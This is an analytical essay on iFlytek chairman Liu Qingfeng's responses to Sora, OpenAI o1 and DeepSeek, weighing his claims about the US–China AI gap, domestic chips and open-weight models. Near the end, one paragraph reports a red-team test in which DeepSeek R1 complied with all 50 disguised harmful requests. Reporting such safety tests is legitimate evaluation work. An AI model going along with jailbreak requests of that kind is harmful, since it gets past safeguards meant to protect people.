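# Liu Qingfeng's responses to Sora, OpenAI o1 and DeepSeek, 2024–2025

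## Liu Qingfeng, iFlytek and the answer to Sora, January to June 2024

Liu Qingfeng is the founder and chairman of iFlytek, a Chinese artificial intelligence company in Hefei, Anhui province. He is also a deputy to the National People's Congress, China's legislature, which holds its full session every March. In 2024 and 2025 he spoke often about how far Chinese AI lagged behind American AI, both as a legislator and as the head of a company that sold a competing product.

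iFlytek began in 1999 with speech technology, and Caixin's *Iflytek Challenges OpenAI With New Version* (2024) still introduced it as a "speech-recognition and AI company". Among the milestones that the company lists in iFLYTEK's *ESG Report 2024* (2025) are a national engineering research centre for speech and language processing, Chinese–English speech translation in 2018, and a machine-reading test on which its system beat the human average in 2019. Its language model, Spark (Xinghuo in Chinese, SparkDesk in some English reports), came out on 6 May 2023. Schools and clinics are its main markets. In a filing of April 2024, 科大讯飞 (2024), as the company is called in Chinese, counted more than 50,000 schools among the users of its education products.

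In October 2019 the US Department of Commerce put iFlytek on its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to listed organisations. The department cited human rights abuses against Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. When large language models arrived, iFlytek therefore needed Chinese chips, which it got from the telecoms company Huawei, itself on the list since May 2019. Liu told Cheng (2024), in *Riding the AI wave*, that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, had sent his highest-level team to Hefei to work on Spark, and that training efficiency had since risen to 90 percent. Cheng does not specify the Nvidia chip or the task behind that figure.

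This history gives Liu a commercial interest in what he says about chips. 科大讯飞's *2024 年度董事会工作报告* (2025), the annual report of iFlytek's board, calls Spark the only general model open to the Chinese public that is built entirely on domestic compute, meaning Chinese-designed chips and their software. It also says iFlytek won more large-model tenders in 2024 than any competitor, by number and by value. A customer who must avoid American technology has a reason to choose Spark even if another model is better. If the state spends more on domestic compute, iFlytek gains both as a user of the chips and as the company with the longest record of training on them. None of this makes Liu wrong, but when he describes Spark's standing, he is describing a product his company sells.

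### Foundation models and the chips that train them

A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, "pre-trained on huge datasets" (China Daily, 2024), on which companies build specialised models and products. Liu usually calls it the "base" (底座).

During training, a language model receives text in small chunks called tokens and predicts the next one. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error slightly. Nearly all of this work is multiplying large tables of numbers. An ordinary processor does a few of these operations at a time, while a graphics processing unit (GPU) or a dedicated AI chip does thousands. No single chip can hold or train a model of GPT-4's size, so engineers connect thousands of them into a cluster, where the chips must constantly exchange results. If the connections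 are slow or the software is immature, even good chips spend much of their time waiting.

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, has not published the size of its training runs, and outside estimates vary. According to TMTPost's *China's Large AI Models Likely to Lead the World*, Zheng Weimin, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, estimated that GPT-4 used 10,000 GPUs for 11 months, with nearly half of that time spent preparing data. 中国电子报's *为什么偏偏是Sora* (2024) cites industry insiders who said one training run of ChatGPT used about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips. In early 2024, US export rules barred sales of the A100 and its successors, the H100 and H200, to China. *Sora's Surge* (Shan, 2024) cites an estimate that China had about 500,000 GPUs in total at the time, when a single American company such as Meta or Microsoft might buy millions.

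### The argument about Sora

On 15 February 2024, OpenAI presented Sora, a model that generates videos up to a minute long from written descriptions. The best-known rivals generated three or four seconds at a time, and users could extend those clips to 16 seconds at most. Shan records that within a week, "Has Sora Once Again Expanded The Gap Between Chinese And American AI?" was trending on Weibo, the Chinese social network.

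Liu responded to Sora at and after the March session of China's legislature. China Daily's *Experts confident nation can close Sino-U.S. AI gap* (2024) carried the best-known version of his response on 21 March. He said there was no need to be "overly anxious". Sora was just "a successful implementation of basic capabilities of GPT-4 in the video sector", he argued, so China and the United States were still competing over the foundation model. He said Chinese companies were confident of building a good one, so it was "impossible for the country to be left with a huge gap".

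His remarks in Chinese are more guarded. 陈 and 张 (2024) interviewed him for the Chinese edition of Global Times, which published *中美人工智能发展各有什么优势* on 11 March. He called general foundation models the "main battlefield" and described Sora as a specialised offshoot of GPT-4 and GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that also takes images. He expected Spark to match the current best level of GPT-4 and GPT-4V within six months. But he said GPT-5 could then widen the gap to more than a year, and that China would need one to two years to close it again, if it organised its computing power, data and model training for an all-out pursuit. Ten days later, this conditional forecast appeared in China Daily as a claim of impossibility.

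The condition matched his request to the legislature. On 5 March he had proposed a national plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle a wide range of tasks. The plan was to cover a domestic computing ecosystem, data sharing, evaluation standards, early-stage research, talent, law and ethics, according to China Trade News (2024, in Chinese). He told Ma (2024), in *Deputy calls for national plan for AGI development in the country*, that China lagged behind the United States in key aspects and had to "concentrate national resources to catch up rapidly". iFlytek sent the press a document on the motion, according to Global Times' *China ought to formulate AGI development plan* (2024). His calm about Sora and his alarm about foundation models both supported his request for investment in foundation models.

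The claim that Sora applies GPT-4's abilities to video is the weakest part of the argument. OpenAI's technical report on Sora, *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), describes a separate model with its own training. One network compresses videos into a smaller representation, which the researchers cut into "spacetime patches", small blocks that cover part of the picture for a short stretch of time. They add noise to the patches and train Sora to recover the clean ones. To make a new video, Sora starts from patches of pure noise and cleans them up, and a decoder turns the result into pixels. GPT-4 instead predicts the next token of text, and the report does not mention it by name.

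Sora does owe a good deal to language models. It is a transformer, the same type of neural network as GPT, and its designers modelled the patches on text tokens. They also found that quality rises markedly with more training compute, as language researchers had found earlier. A GPT model expands the user's short prompt into a detailed description before Sora receives it. For the training videos, OpenAI trained a separate captioning model to write detailed descriptions, a technique it took from its image generator DALL·E 3. OpenAI says on its product page that Sora "builds on past research in DALL·E and GPT models". The company withheld the implementation details, so GPT-4 may have played some further part, for instance in the captioning. On the published evidence, though, Sora's ability to make video came from training on video.

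Liu's conclusion could still hold despite this correction, because if the same skills and chips produce both kinds of model, the country that is ahead in foundation models should tend to be ahead in video too. The record since 2024 does not fit that prediction well. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, launched its video model Kling in June 2024, according to China Daily's *Video generation AI creating new niche* (2025). OpenAI opened Sora to the public only in the second half of that year, according to 9to5Google. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that Sora was using a great deal of scarce computing power. By then the top version of Sora ranked 19th on one text-to-video leaderboard, behind models from ByteDance, Kling, xAI and Google, and Sora was losing roughly $1 million a day, according to *OpenAI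 Exits Video Generation*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The app was due to close in April, and developers were due to lose access in September.

China has not taken the lead in video outright. DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型* reported that in early November 2026 a Google model went to the top of both video lists on Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous outputs. The same article put Kling's value at about $18 billion after a new funding round. IT之家's weekly summary of the Arena results, *AI大模型周榜* (2026), listed ByteDance's Seedance models sixth and seventh in video in mid-November and Alibaba's Wan 3.0 eighth. In IT之家's general ranking for the last week of November, the best Chinese model was only 22nd. Chinese companies therefore rank higher in video than in general models, which would be surprising if video ability depended on the base model. Liu was right that Sora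 was no reason for panic, but the reason he gave was largely mistaken. Companies turned out to be able to compete in video separately, and Kuaishou and ByteDance had plenty of material to train on because they run two of the largest short-video platforms.

His confidence that Chinese firms could build a good foundation model has held up better. The model in 22nd place, Kimi K3 from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, had 1,488 points, close to the 1,527 of the leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. On the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point difference means voters would prefer the leader in about 56% of comparisons that don't end in a tie. The votes reflect what users like, and models can differ much more on hard technical problems.

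The last step, from a good model to no huge gap, needs a premise that Liu left out of the China Daily version. If the leader releases a new generation every T months and the follower needs L months to match each one, the follower catches up before the next release only when L is shorter than T. Otherwise it is always behind, even though each model it builds would have led the field a little earlier. The gap therefore depends on how L changes when each generation takes more chips than the last and the follower cannot buy the best ones. Liu's remarks to 陈 and 张 suggest that L is growing, since he estimated six months to match GPT-4 and one to two years to match GPT-5, the latter only with a national effort.

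### Other estimates of the gap

Several other prominent figures estimated the gap that spring, and they disagreed more about its cause than its length. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360 and a member of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), the country's top advisory body, thought that China mainly lacked direction. He told Global Times (*Chinese firms can narrow AI gap with US*, 2024) that now everyone knew OpenAI's early bet on the transformer had paid off, Chinese teams could follow within one to two years, because Sora and similar models are "fundamentally software". He thought it would be hard for the time being to beat GPT-4 as a general model, but "entirely possible" to beat it in particular industries.

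Zhou's view of Sora itself was nearly the opposite of Liu's. He regarded the videos as a by-product. He argued that a model must pick up some common sense about how things behave to show a dog playing in falling snow, and that robots and self-driving cars will need the same knowledge. OpenAI similarly saw Sora as a step towards simulating the physical world, though it admitted that the model got breaking glass wrong and did not always show a bite missing from food after someone had eaten some. When it shut the product down, it kept the research team working on world simulation for robotics. If Zhou and OpenAI are right, video is one of the routes to a more general model, and Liu drew too sharp a line between the main battlefield and its offshoots.

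Xu Jiuping, a Sichuan University professor and fellow CPPCC member, told Chen and Zhang that China was more than a year behind. He noted that American AI companies received $70 billion of venture capital in 2023, compared with $15 billion for Chinese ones, and that Americans held 1,146 places on a 2022 list of the most influential AI scholars, compared with 232 for Chinese scholars. Xu did not explain how he derived a gap of more than a year from these figures, which measure resources. He was also unimpressed by how Sora handled physics, because many of its clips showed flaws on closer inspection.

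The bleakest assessment came from Zeng Yi, the head of China Electronics Corporation, a large state-owned group that designs chips. He told a CPPCC meeting in early March that the gap was "still huge" and that China risked "an even wider gap" without decisive measures, as South China Morning Post's *'Two sessions' 2024* (2024) reported. He said that neither finding more uses for the technology nor a breakthrough in any one technique would solve the problem, which is hard to reconcile with Zhou's plan to win in particular industries. Zeng was closer to Liu than his tone suggests, because both men expected the gap to grow unless the state acted, and both ran companies that stood to benefit if it did. They differed mainly over hardware. Zeng thought the lag ran through the whole industry, including chips, while Liu assumed in his six-month forecast that the work with Huawei had already removed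 most of the hardware obstacle. Zhou treated the lag as a software problem, which imitation can fix quickly.

### Spark 4.0 and the GPT-5 forecast

iFlytek had set itself a deadline. On releasing Spark 3.5 in January 2024, the company said that the model beat GPT-4 Turbo, an upgrade of GPT-4 from November 2023, in language understanding and mathematics, and that it reached 91 percent of the level of OpenAI's best model in multimodal understanding, which means handling images and other media as well as text. Spark would match GPT-4 Turbo "in an all-around way" by the end of June.

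Liu presented Spark 4.0 in Beijing on 27 June, three days before the deadline. He said that it outperformed GPT-4 Turbo in text generation, language comprehension, knowledge questions, logical reasoning and mathematics. China Daily reported that it also came first on eight international benchmarks. Cheyenne Dong of the news site TechNode wrote that Spark 4.0 still trailed in coding and multimodal abilities, and that iFlytek had trained it exclusively on the platform it built with Huawei.

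By the company's own account, it had kept most of its promise but not the "all-around" part. Coding is a serious omission, since programming became one of the main commercial uses of these models. GPT-4 Turbo was also no longer OpenAI's newest model, though press reports of the launch called it the company's top one. OpenAI had released its successor, GPT-4o, on 13 May, with better handling of images and speech, where Spark was behind. The comparison was also iFlytek's own. The launch does support a narrower claim that mattered a great deal to Liu: a company on the Entity List could train a competitive language model without Nvidia chips, about seven months behind the American model it had chosen as its yardstick.

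The launch came in the same week as news that OpenAI planned to block access to its technology from China. Liu replied that only a prosperous and independent ecosystem could secure the future of Chinese AI. He also repeated his March forecast: GPT-5 would have more parameters, a longer training run and more data, so its release would leave China further behind, perhaps by over a year. He asked his audience to face the difference with the United States "in a scientific and rational way" and to be confident that it would not become a "generation gap". It is unusual for a chairman to tell customers at a product launch that the product will soon fall behind. The warning was specific enough to be proved wrong, though it also supported his case for state investment.

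GPT-5 appeared in August 2025, more than a year later. At the University of Hong Kong, 蒋, 鲁 and colleagues (2025) tested more than 30 of that month's American and Chinese models in Chinese for *中文语境下高阶人工智能模型推理能力评测报告*. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led on olympiad-style problems, where the Chinese models fell short. The GPT series also led in reasoning over images and text, though ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro placed among the best in the world. Liu was right that American models were ahead, at least for the hardest reasoning. The study can't show whether they were more than a year ahead, because it ranked the models on a single date.

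## OpenAI o1 and the first Spark X1, September 2024 to January 2025

In June 2024 Liu expected the next American lead to come from GPT-5. It came sooner, from a model trained in a different way. On 12 September OpenAI released a preview of o1, a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. According to OpenAI's announcement (2024), o1 placed in the 89th percentile on programming contest questions. It also scored high enough on the AIME, a 15-question qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, to rank among the country's top 500 students. It solved 74 percent of that year's AIME problems, compared with 12 percent for GPT-4o. These results were for the full version of o1, which OpenAI did not release until 5 December, and the preview was clearly weaker.

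### How a reasoning model works

An ordinary language model does roughly the same amount of calculation for each token it produces, however hard the question is. If it has to begin with the answer, it can do very little calculation first. In OpenAI's recorded talk *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), the researcher Giambattista Parascandolo gave an example from his 2021 experiments with GPT-3. A shop sells 29 bags of potatoes in the morning and 17 in the afternoon, and each bag weighs 7 kilograms. How many kilograms does it sell that day?

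GPT-3's direct answer was 46, the total number of bags. When Parascandolo told it to think first, it wrote that the morning's bags weighed 203 kilograms (29 × 7) and the afternoon's weighed 119 (17 × 7). It then added the two and got the correct answer, 322. He had not retrained the model. The written steps help because each new token depends on all the text before it, so once 203 and 119 are written down, the model only has to add them.

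Prompting of this kind was unreliable, and GPT-3 could not sustain the reasoning for long. Models also had few examples to imitate, since people rarely write down their inner monologue. OpenAI's solution was reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its own attempts. OpenAI has not published o1's algorithm, but in the general method, the model writes many solutions to a problem with a known answer, a program marks each one right or wrong, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the kinds of steps found in correct solutions more likely. Mathematics and programming suit this method because a computer can check the results with little computation.

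Ahmed El-Kishky, another researcher in the talk, said several behaviors emerged from this training: the model goes back to fix mistakes, drops an approach that isn't working and splits a hard problem into smaller ones. He showed o1 decoding a cipher from a single example. After anagrams and simple letter substitutions failed, it found that each pair of letters stood for the letter halfway between them in the alphabet, so "ac" would mean "b".

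o1 also became more accurate when it spent more computing time on an answer. Parascandolo said that earlier models gained almost nothing from extra time, and that GPT-2 would not get far even with months to think about a problem. o1's developers told Sequoia Capital, in *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI’s o1 Research Team*, that they had found strong scaling laws for computing at the answering stage, meaning that results improve predictably as computing increases. On AIME, o1 scored 74 percent with one attempt per problem. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised the score to 83 percent, a gain of nine points for 64 times the computing.

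After o1, Liu's account of the race was incomplete. In June he had attributed the coming gap to parameters, training time and data, all of which concern the foundation model. A company could now also gain ground by using reinforcement learning to train an existing model to reason. This too takes a great deal of computing, because the model has to write out an enormous number of attempts, so a shortage of chips could still hold a company back.

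### The promise of October 2024

Five weeks after o1 appeared, iFlytek was still describing progress in terms of model size. On 19 October, Jiang Tao, a vice-president and the board secretary, and Wang Ming, the chief financial officer, held a call with investors about the third quarter. iFlytek's record of the call does not mention o1. In it, one investor asked about the rising cost of pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, at a time when Chinese companies were reportedly choosing between pre-training and products. iFlytek answered that a model with more parameters may have a stronger base, and that it expected the state to support its computing needs, so it would not have to spend much more of its own money.

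iFlytek responded to o1 on 24 October, at its annual developer festival. It released Spark 4.0 Turbo, an upgrade of its general model, which it said surpassed GPT-4o in mathematics and coding, as TechNode (2024) reported. Coding had been one of the weak points of Spark 4.0 in June, so this would have been real progress in four months.

China Daily (2025) wrote on its regional site that Spark 4.0 Turbo outperformed GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in a wider comparison across 14 mainstream tests. It added that the tests came from bodies including OpenAI and the Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute. These bodies published the questions but did not necessarily run the comparison. iFLYTEK's own annual report for 2024 makes a weaker claim, that Spark came first in nine of the 14 tests.

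None of this was a response to o1, since GPT-4o was OpenAI's general model from May. On reasoning, iFlytek said it had validated algorithms for long chains of thought, tree search and self-critique, and promised to reach o1-like ability in mathematics by the end of the year.

A long chain of thought is the potato calculation extended to hundreds or thousands of steps, including checks and dead ends. The main difficulty is that errors accumulate. If each step is right 99 percent of the time and nothing corrects the mistakes, a 100-step solution is entirely right only about 37 percent of the time (0.99 to the power of 100).

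Tree search deals with this by exploring several routes at once. At each stage the model proposes several next steps, a scoring program rates the partial solutions, and only the best ones continue. With three options at each of four stages, a complete tree contains 120 steps. Keeping the best two partial solutions at every stage reduces that to 21. The method depends on accurate scoring, because a program that underrates a correct but odd-looking first step will discard the solution it leads to.

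In self-critique, the model reviews and revises its own draft. This could expose the error in GPT-3's answer of 46 kilograms, since the morning's 29 bags alone weigh far more. But a model may repeat in its review the misunderstanding that caused the error, which is why training on problems with known answers matters so much.

The three methods overlap. When o1 gives up one approach and tries another within a single chain of thought, it is doing something like search and critique together. iFlytek's list was therefore a plausible set of methods for building a model like o1. But "validated" can mean only that a method worked in a small experiment, and the hard part is usually making it work in a large training run.

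### Liu's silence and other men's estimates

We found no statement by Liu himself from September to December 2024 about o1 or the size of the gap with the United States. The October promise came from the company, not from Liu personally. The last forecast that is certainly his is from June, before o1 was released.

Other Chinese executives did speak, and they disagreed. In September Robin Li, the head of the internet company Baidu, said in a closed-door address that the gap between Chinese models and OpenAI's would probably widen. According to TMTPost, he considered computing power critical and thought open-source models were too inefficient to close the gap. Liu had said something similar in June, and both Baidu and iFlytek had proprietary models to sell.

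Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the start-up 01.AI, gave a much smaller figure, five months, on 16 October. In TMTPost's *Top LLMs in China and the U.S. Only 5 Months Apart* (2024), he said that his new model, Yi-Lightning, had overtaken the 13 May version of GPT-4o in user votes on Arena. It ranked sixth in the world and first in China. The five months are evidently the time between the two models. The figure is a fair measure of how long it took to match GPT-4o in users' eyes, but it leaves out o1, which was already a month old. A follower can make the gap look shorter by comparing itself with an older model, as iFlytek did again in October with GPT-4o.

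### The release of Spark X1

iFlytek released Spark X1 on 15 January 2025. The chip industry news site ijiwei published the fullest account of the launch. Researchers from iFlytek's research institute showed the model answering questions from China's college entrance examination, the AIME and high school olympiads. X1 gave correct answers and set out its method step by step. iFlytek described it as breaking problems down, exploring and checking its own ideas, and learning from feedback on whether its answers were right, which is the same general recipe as o1's.

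The company said that X1 ranked first in China in Chinese-language mathematics and was the country's first and, at the time, only reasoning model trained entirely on domestic compute. Huawei helped make this kind of training work. ijiwei lists three problems that the two companies solved together, but doesn't specify what each company contributed. The cluster had to switch quickly between writing solutions and updating the parameters, because reinforcement learning alternates between the two. It also had to generate many very long solutions. Finally, engineers had to tune the operators, the small programs that carry out basic calculations on a chip, because those for Nvidia's hardware are more mature.

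*China releases Spark X1 deep reasoning model* (Liu Jiaxin, 2025), a report for the state broadcaster CGTN, made two stronger claims. It described X1 as "jointly developed" by iFlytek and Huawei, and it cited iFlytek's researchers as saying that X1 surpassed o1 in some tests. ijiwei names the same tests, including the AIME and MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems, but claims only that X1 came first in China on several measures. Neither account gives scores or makes clear which version of o1 X1 had surpassed. The version matters because the full o1 did much better than the preview on the AIME.

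A live demonstration can show that a model reasons in steps, but not how often it is right, because the company chooses the questions. If the questions come from past exams, they and their solutions may also have been in the model's training data. College entrance questions were not a demanding test by then anyway. A user who tried o1 in September reported on the technology blog 01.me (2024) that it scored more than 120 out of 150 on that year's mathematics paper and finished in ten minutes.

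The accounts of the launch also omit the model's size and how much computing it used, so readers cannot check iFlytek's claim, repeated in its annual report, that X1 achieved leading results with less computing power. iFlytek also said that X1's methods brought accuracy to 90 percent in specialist diagnosis and in checking complex patient records, but ijiwei does not describe the test or give the accuracy of doctors or of the previous system. Teachers in about a hundred pilot areas had access to X1, and those who tried it praised its ability to solve one problem in several ways.

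X1 came 15 days after the deadline promised in October, which hardly matters for a project of this kind. It arrived about four months after the o1 preview, whereas Spark 4.0 had come seven months after GPT-4 Turbo. As promised, it focused on mathematics. The launch supports the claim that iFlytek could train a working reasoning model on Chinese chips, which nobody had shown before, but the claim that X1 equalled o1 in quality rested only on the company's word.

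iFlytek also used X1 to write training data for Spark 4.0 Turbo, which improved that model's mathematics. A reasoning model can thus strengthen the general model it came from, which makes Liu's distinction between the foundation model and its offshoots harder to maintain.

### Other Chinese reasoning models

Several Chinese companies answered o1 before iFlytek released X1, so iFlytek's claim to be first depended on the chips used for X1. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company, released R1-Lite-Preview on its chat site on 20 November 2024. Alibaba followed about a week later with QwQ-32B-Preview, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Both companies published AIME scores of 50 percent or slightly more, compared with about 45 percent for the o1 preview. The Beijing companies Moonshot AI and Zhipu also presented reasoning models before the end of the year. iFlytek gave outsiders less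 to check than Alibaba, whose model they could test themselves.

Academic groups also moved quickly, and their work shows that a good score may prove little. In October's *O1 Replication Journey*, Qin and colleagues (2024) trained a model on complete records of problem-solving, including trial and error, reflection and backtracking. With only 327 examples, it did over 8 percent better on a set of mathematics problems than a conventionally trained model. This suggests that a capable model needs rather few examples to pick up the style of reasoning, though the trained model was still far from matching o1.

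A month later the same group, based largely at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, outscored the o1 preview with a much easier method. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) trained another model to imitate answers collected from o1 itself, a technique called distillation. They warned that distillation was widespread among attempts to replicate o1 and often undisclosed. A team that distils o1 can match its scores without learning how to train such a model from scratch, but it must then wait for OpenAI's next release to improve further.

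There is no evidence that iFlytek trained X1 on o1's answers. The company described training with feedback on right and wrong answers and working with Huawei to generate solutions quickly, which suggests it did its own reinforcement learning. But it published too little in January for outsiders to rule out distillation.

Some larger companies took longer. Baidu released its reasoning model, also called X1, in March 2025, according to Fortune's *Baidu releases reasoning AI model to take on DeepSeek* (2025). By then, the Chinese model that competitors aimed to beat was DeepSeek's R1, which had come out five days after Spark X1.

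## DeepSeek and open-weight competition, January to April 2025

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model like o1 and Spark X1, on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek reported that R1 came close to o1's performance after large-scale reinforcement learning with very little labelled data. The company also published R1's weights (its trained parameters) and let anyone use them commercially for free, according to 环球网's *锚定AI普惠“新坐标”* (2025). Customers could therefore download a model of roughly o1's quality and run it on their own machines.

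DeepSeek charged customers who used its servers 16 yuan per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged 438 yuan for o1, according to 重庆商报's *DeepSeek“吸睛”破局背后* (2025). A 5,000-token answer, not unusual for a reasoning model, would cost 0.08 yuan from R1 and 2.19 yuan from o1.

On 27 January DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's American app store. *DeepSeek太快了，还是“豆包们”变慢了？* (宋, 2025) reported that Nvidia's shares fell by about 17 percent the same day, a loss of $589 billion and the largest for any company in US stock market history. OpenAI and Baidu soon announced more free access to their chatbots. Baidu also decided to open its next model, Ernie 4.5, reversing the position Robin Li had taken in September.

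R1 also cast doubt on Liu's forecast of how quickly Chinese companies could follow. It came four months after the o1 preview and about six weeks after the full version, far sooner than the year or more he had forecast for GPT-5. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who studies Chinese AI, said he had also misjudged the pace, telling Fortune (2025), "A lot of us, including myself, got this wrong."

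iFlytek's more immediate problem was commercial. Spark was a closed model, so customers paid iFlytek to use it over the internet or install it on their own servers. Government bodies and hospitals often want to install models on their own servers to keep their data in-house, and they could now do this with R1 without a licence fee. S&P Global (2025) warned that start-ups could build better products on DeepSeek's model and seriously disrupt China's established technology companies. That March, Liu described iFlytek's strategy as "1+N", one base model with many industry models on top (爱集微 [ijiwei], 2025), but competitors could now get a base model free from DeepSeek.

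### Mixture of experts

R1 was cheap to run partly because it is a mixture-of-experts model. An ordinary, dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture of experts replaces the largest block of calculation in most layers with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token.

If a layer has eight experts and the router picks two, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the layer's output is 0.7 times the first expert's output plus 0.3 times the second's. The other six are not used. The router learns which experts to pick during training, along with the rest of the model. Despite the name, the experts rarely correspond to subjects such as medicine or law.

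R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them, about 5.5 percent, for any one token. Processing a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter, so R1 needs about 74 billion operations where a dense model of the same size would need 1.34 trillion. This lets engineers build a very large model, which can store more knowledge, without a matching rise in the computation needed for each answer.

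The design still requires enough memory to load all 671 billion parameters, because the router may choose any of the experts for the next token. The experts are spread over many chips, so those chips must constantly exchange data, and if the router overuses a few experts, some chips will be overloaded while others wait. Spark X1, a dense model with 70 billion parameters, did about twice as much arithmetic per token as R1 but took up roughly a tenth of the memory, which iFlytek soon made a selling point for customers with few chips.

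### Selling DeepSeek alongside Spark

By the end of February iFlytek was selling DeepSeek's model as well as its own. On 28 February it launched with Huawei a new version of its Spark appliance, a server with Chinese chips, models and software preinstalled. The appliance could run both Spark and DeepSeek. A few days later iFlytek announced the T30, a learning tablet for schoolchildren that used Spark X1 and DeepSeek together.

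吕 and 杨 (2025), analysts at Minsheng Securities, relayed iFlytek's claims for these products in *正式发布星火 X1 与一体机*, a note that also recommended the company's shares. iFlytek said the appliance would improve industry knowledge by 30 percent and reduce hallucinations (fluent but false statements) by 10 percent. The note describes no test or baseline, so the figures are hard to interpret.

iFlytek said its tablet made up for three weaknesses of DeepSeek used alone: a poor grasp of teaching, hallucinations and a lack of data about individual pupils. The lack of pupil data has nothing to do with open weights. No general model has a record of which fractions a particular child got wrong last week, and neither would Spark if iFlytek did not supply it. iFlytek's advantage in pupil data came from its long presence in schools, and it could use that advantage with DeepSeek's model too, as it did on the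 T30.

### Liu's proposals of March 2025

At the March session of the legislature, Liu concentrated on the chips used for training. *LLMs using domestic chips need of hour* (Ma, 2025) reports that he asked for special financial support for companies that develop Chinese AI chips and for those that train language models on them. He also wanted the state to encourage its own enterprises to prioritize models developed on Chinese chips. He said the software for these chips was still weak, with gaps in development platforms. He also saw gaps in open-source training frameworks, the programs that divide a training run among thousands of chips, so he evidently did not object to open-source tools.

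Many delegates asked for more computing power that spring. 环球网's *两会聚焦* (2025) listed similar proposals from Lei Jun, the founder of Xiaomi, and Cao Peng of the retailer JD.com. Liu had a particular reason to want public money, because iFlytek was too small to pay for the AI race by itself. The same article put ByteDance's planned 2025 spending on AI chips at 90 billion yuan, while iFlytek spent 4.58 billion yuan on all its research and development in 2024, according to 科大讯飞.

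Liu's main argument was that every publicly downloadable large language model except Spark had been trained on Nvidia chips. He warned that without an industry built on domestic chips, China would be "building a skyscraper on someone else's foundation".

Taken literally, the claim about Nvidia was wrong. Google trains its downloadable Gemma models on chips it designs itself. In September 2024, the Chinese state-owned operator China Telecom released the weights of TeleChat2, a 115-billion-parameter model that it said it had trained entirely on domestic compute. Even the narrower claim in the board's annual report (科大讯飞) looks doubtful, unless "download" refers to consumer apps. Liu was right about DeepSeek, the most important competitor, which had trained R1 on Nvidia chips.

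His skyscraper image fits companies that make models better than it fits people who use them. Nvidia and the US government can't take R1 away from a hospital that has already downloaded it, and the hospital can run it on Huawei chips. But DeepSeek might struggle to train a successor if the United States cut off its chip supply. That risk was a reasonable argument for supporting Chinese chips. The request about state-owned enterprises is more awkward, because if Spark was the only such model trained on Chinese chips, as Liu said, he was asking the state to favor his own product.

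### The case against open models

iFlytek set out its full position on 22 April 2025, when an investor asked how the boom in open-source models was affecting its business. Liu took part in the briefing with nine other directors and executives, and iFlytek's record of the briefing does not show who answered. The remark that TMTPost's report, by zhangxinyue (2025), attributed to Liu himself was more general: domestic AI capabilities would be key to benefiting from the global AI wave.

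iFlytek argued that open models had made the whole of society more aware of AI, which helped companies that had spent years developing the market. But it said the models were not reliable enough for demanding industries, because they hallucinated, had security flaws and lacked accuracy in specialised work. According to the company, many state-owned enterprises, government bodies, schools and hospitals had tried them at the start of the year and then turned to iFlytek. It concluded that a first-rate closed system built on Chinese chips would meet a firm need.

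Open models enlarged the market. Fortune (2025) reported that by 21 February hundreds of Chinese companies were putting DeepSeek into their products. According to 中国证券报 (2025), the online publisher China Literature had installed its own copy of R1 in a tool for authors, the carmaker FAW Toyota used DeepSeek for customer service, and Sinolink Securities planned to use it to search and process documents and analyse markets. 环球网 (2025) counted more than 200 industry connections, with government and education among the strongest areas, and named the three national telecoms operators among the adopters.

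Very small businesses adopted DeepSeek too. 杨 (2025), in *人工智能加速普及 风险治理提上日程*, described a sock seller in Yiwu who used it to write the text for sales videos in several languages, and noted announcements from universities and hospitals. These examples show how far interest had spread, but many adopters had announced plans or trials that might not lead to purchases.

It is less clear how much of this growth reached iFlytek. At the briefing, the company cited first-quarter revenue growth of 27.74 percent. Growth for the first half of 2025 was 17.01 percent, according to the half-year report, 科大讯飞 (2025), which implies about 10 percent for the second quarter. In the first half of 2026, growth was 6.52 percent, according to 科大讯飞 (2026). Any lasting surge of business from open models did not appear in iFlytek's total revenue.

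Total revenue is an imprecise measure, however, because it includes tablets, translation devices and government projects, and iFlytek was deliberately giving up some low-margin government work. Revenue from model access and hosting, the part of the business closest to language models, rose by 263 percent in 2025, to 385 million yuan, according to iFlytek's record of its April 2026 briefing. This is consistent with a growing market but does not show that open models caused the growth.

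### Reliability and the returning customers

The company gave investors no test results to support its claim that open models were unreliable, but there was some evidence for it. Vectara, an American software company, asked models to summarise short documents and counted the summaries with statements that the documents did not support. The rate was 14.3 percent for R1 and 3.9 percent for V3, the DeepSeek model from which R1 was made. A hospital would have good reason to worry about R1's rate. But openness cannot explain the difference, because DeepSeek had published the weights of both models. R1's additional training in reasoning is a more likely cause.

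Researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania gave R1 50 harmful requests, disguised to get around its safeguards, and it refused none of them. The o1 preview complied with 26 percent and GPT-4o with 86 percent. Both are closed models, so keeping the weights secret does not make a model safe. The test measured compliance with harmful requests, but a government office may worry more about data leaks, and running R1 on its own servers can reduce that risk.

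iFlytek's argument is stronger when it is about the whole system. A hospital needs software that looks up the patient's records, checks the model's answer against medical references and controls who can see it. It also needs someone to call when the software fails. Downloading R1 provides none of this. Many organisations probably discovered in early 2025 that an impressive chatbot needed much more work to become a dependable product. But a supplier can sell them the missing parts around an open model, as iFlytek was already doing with its appliance.

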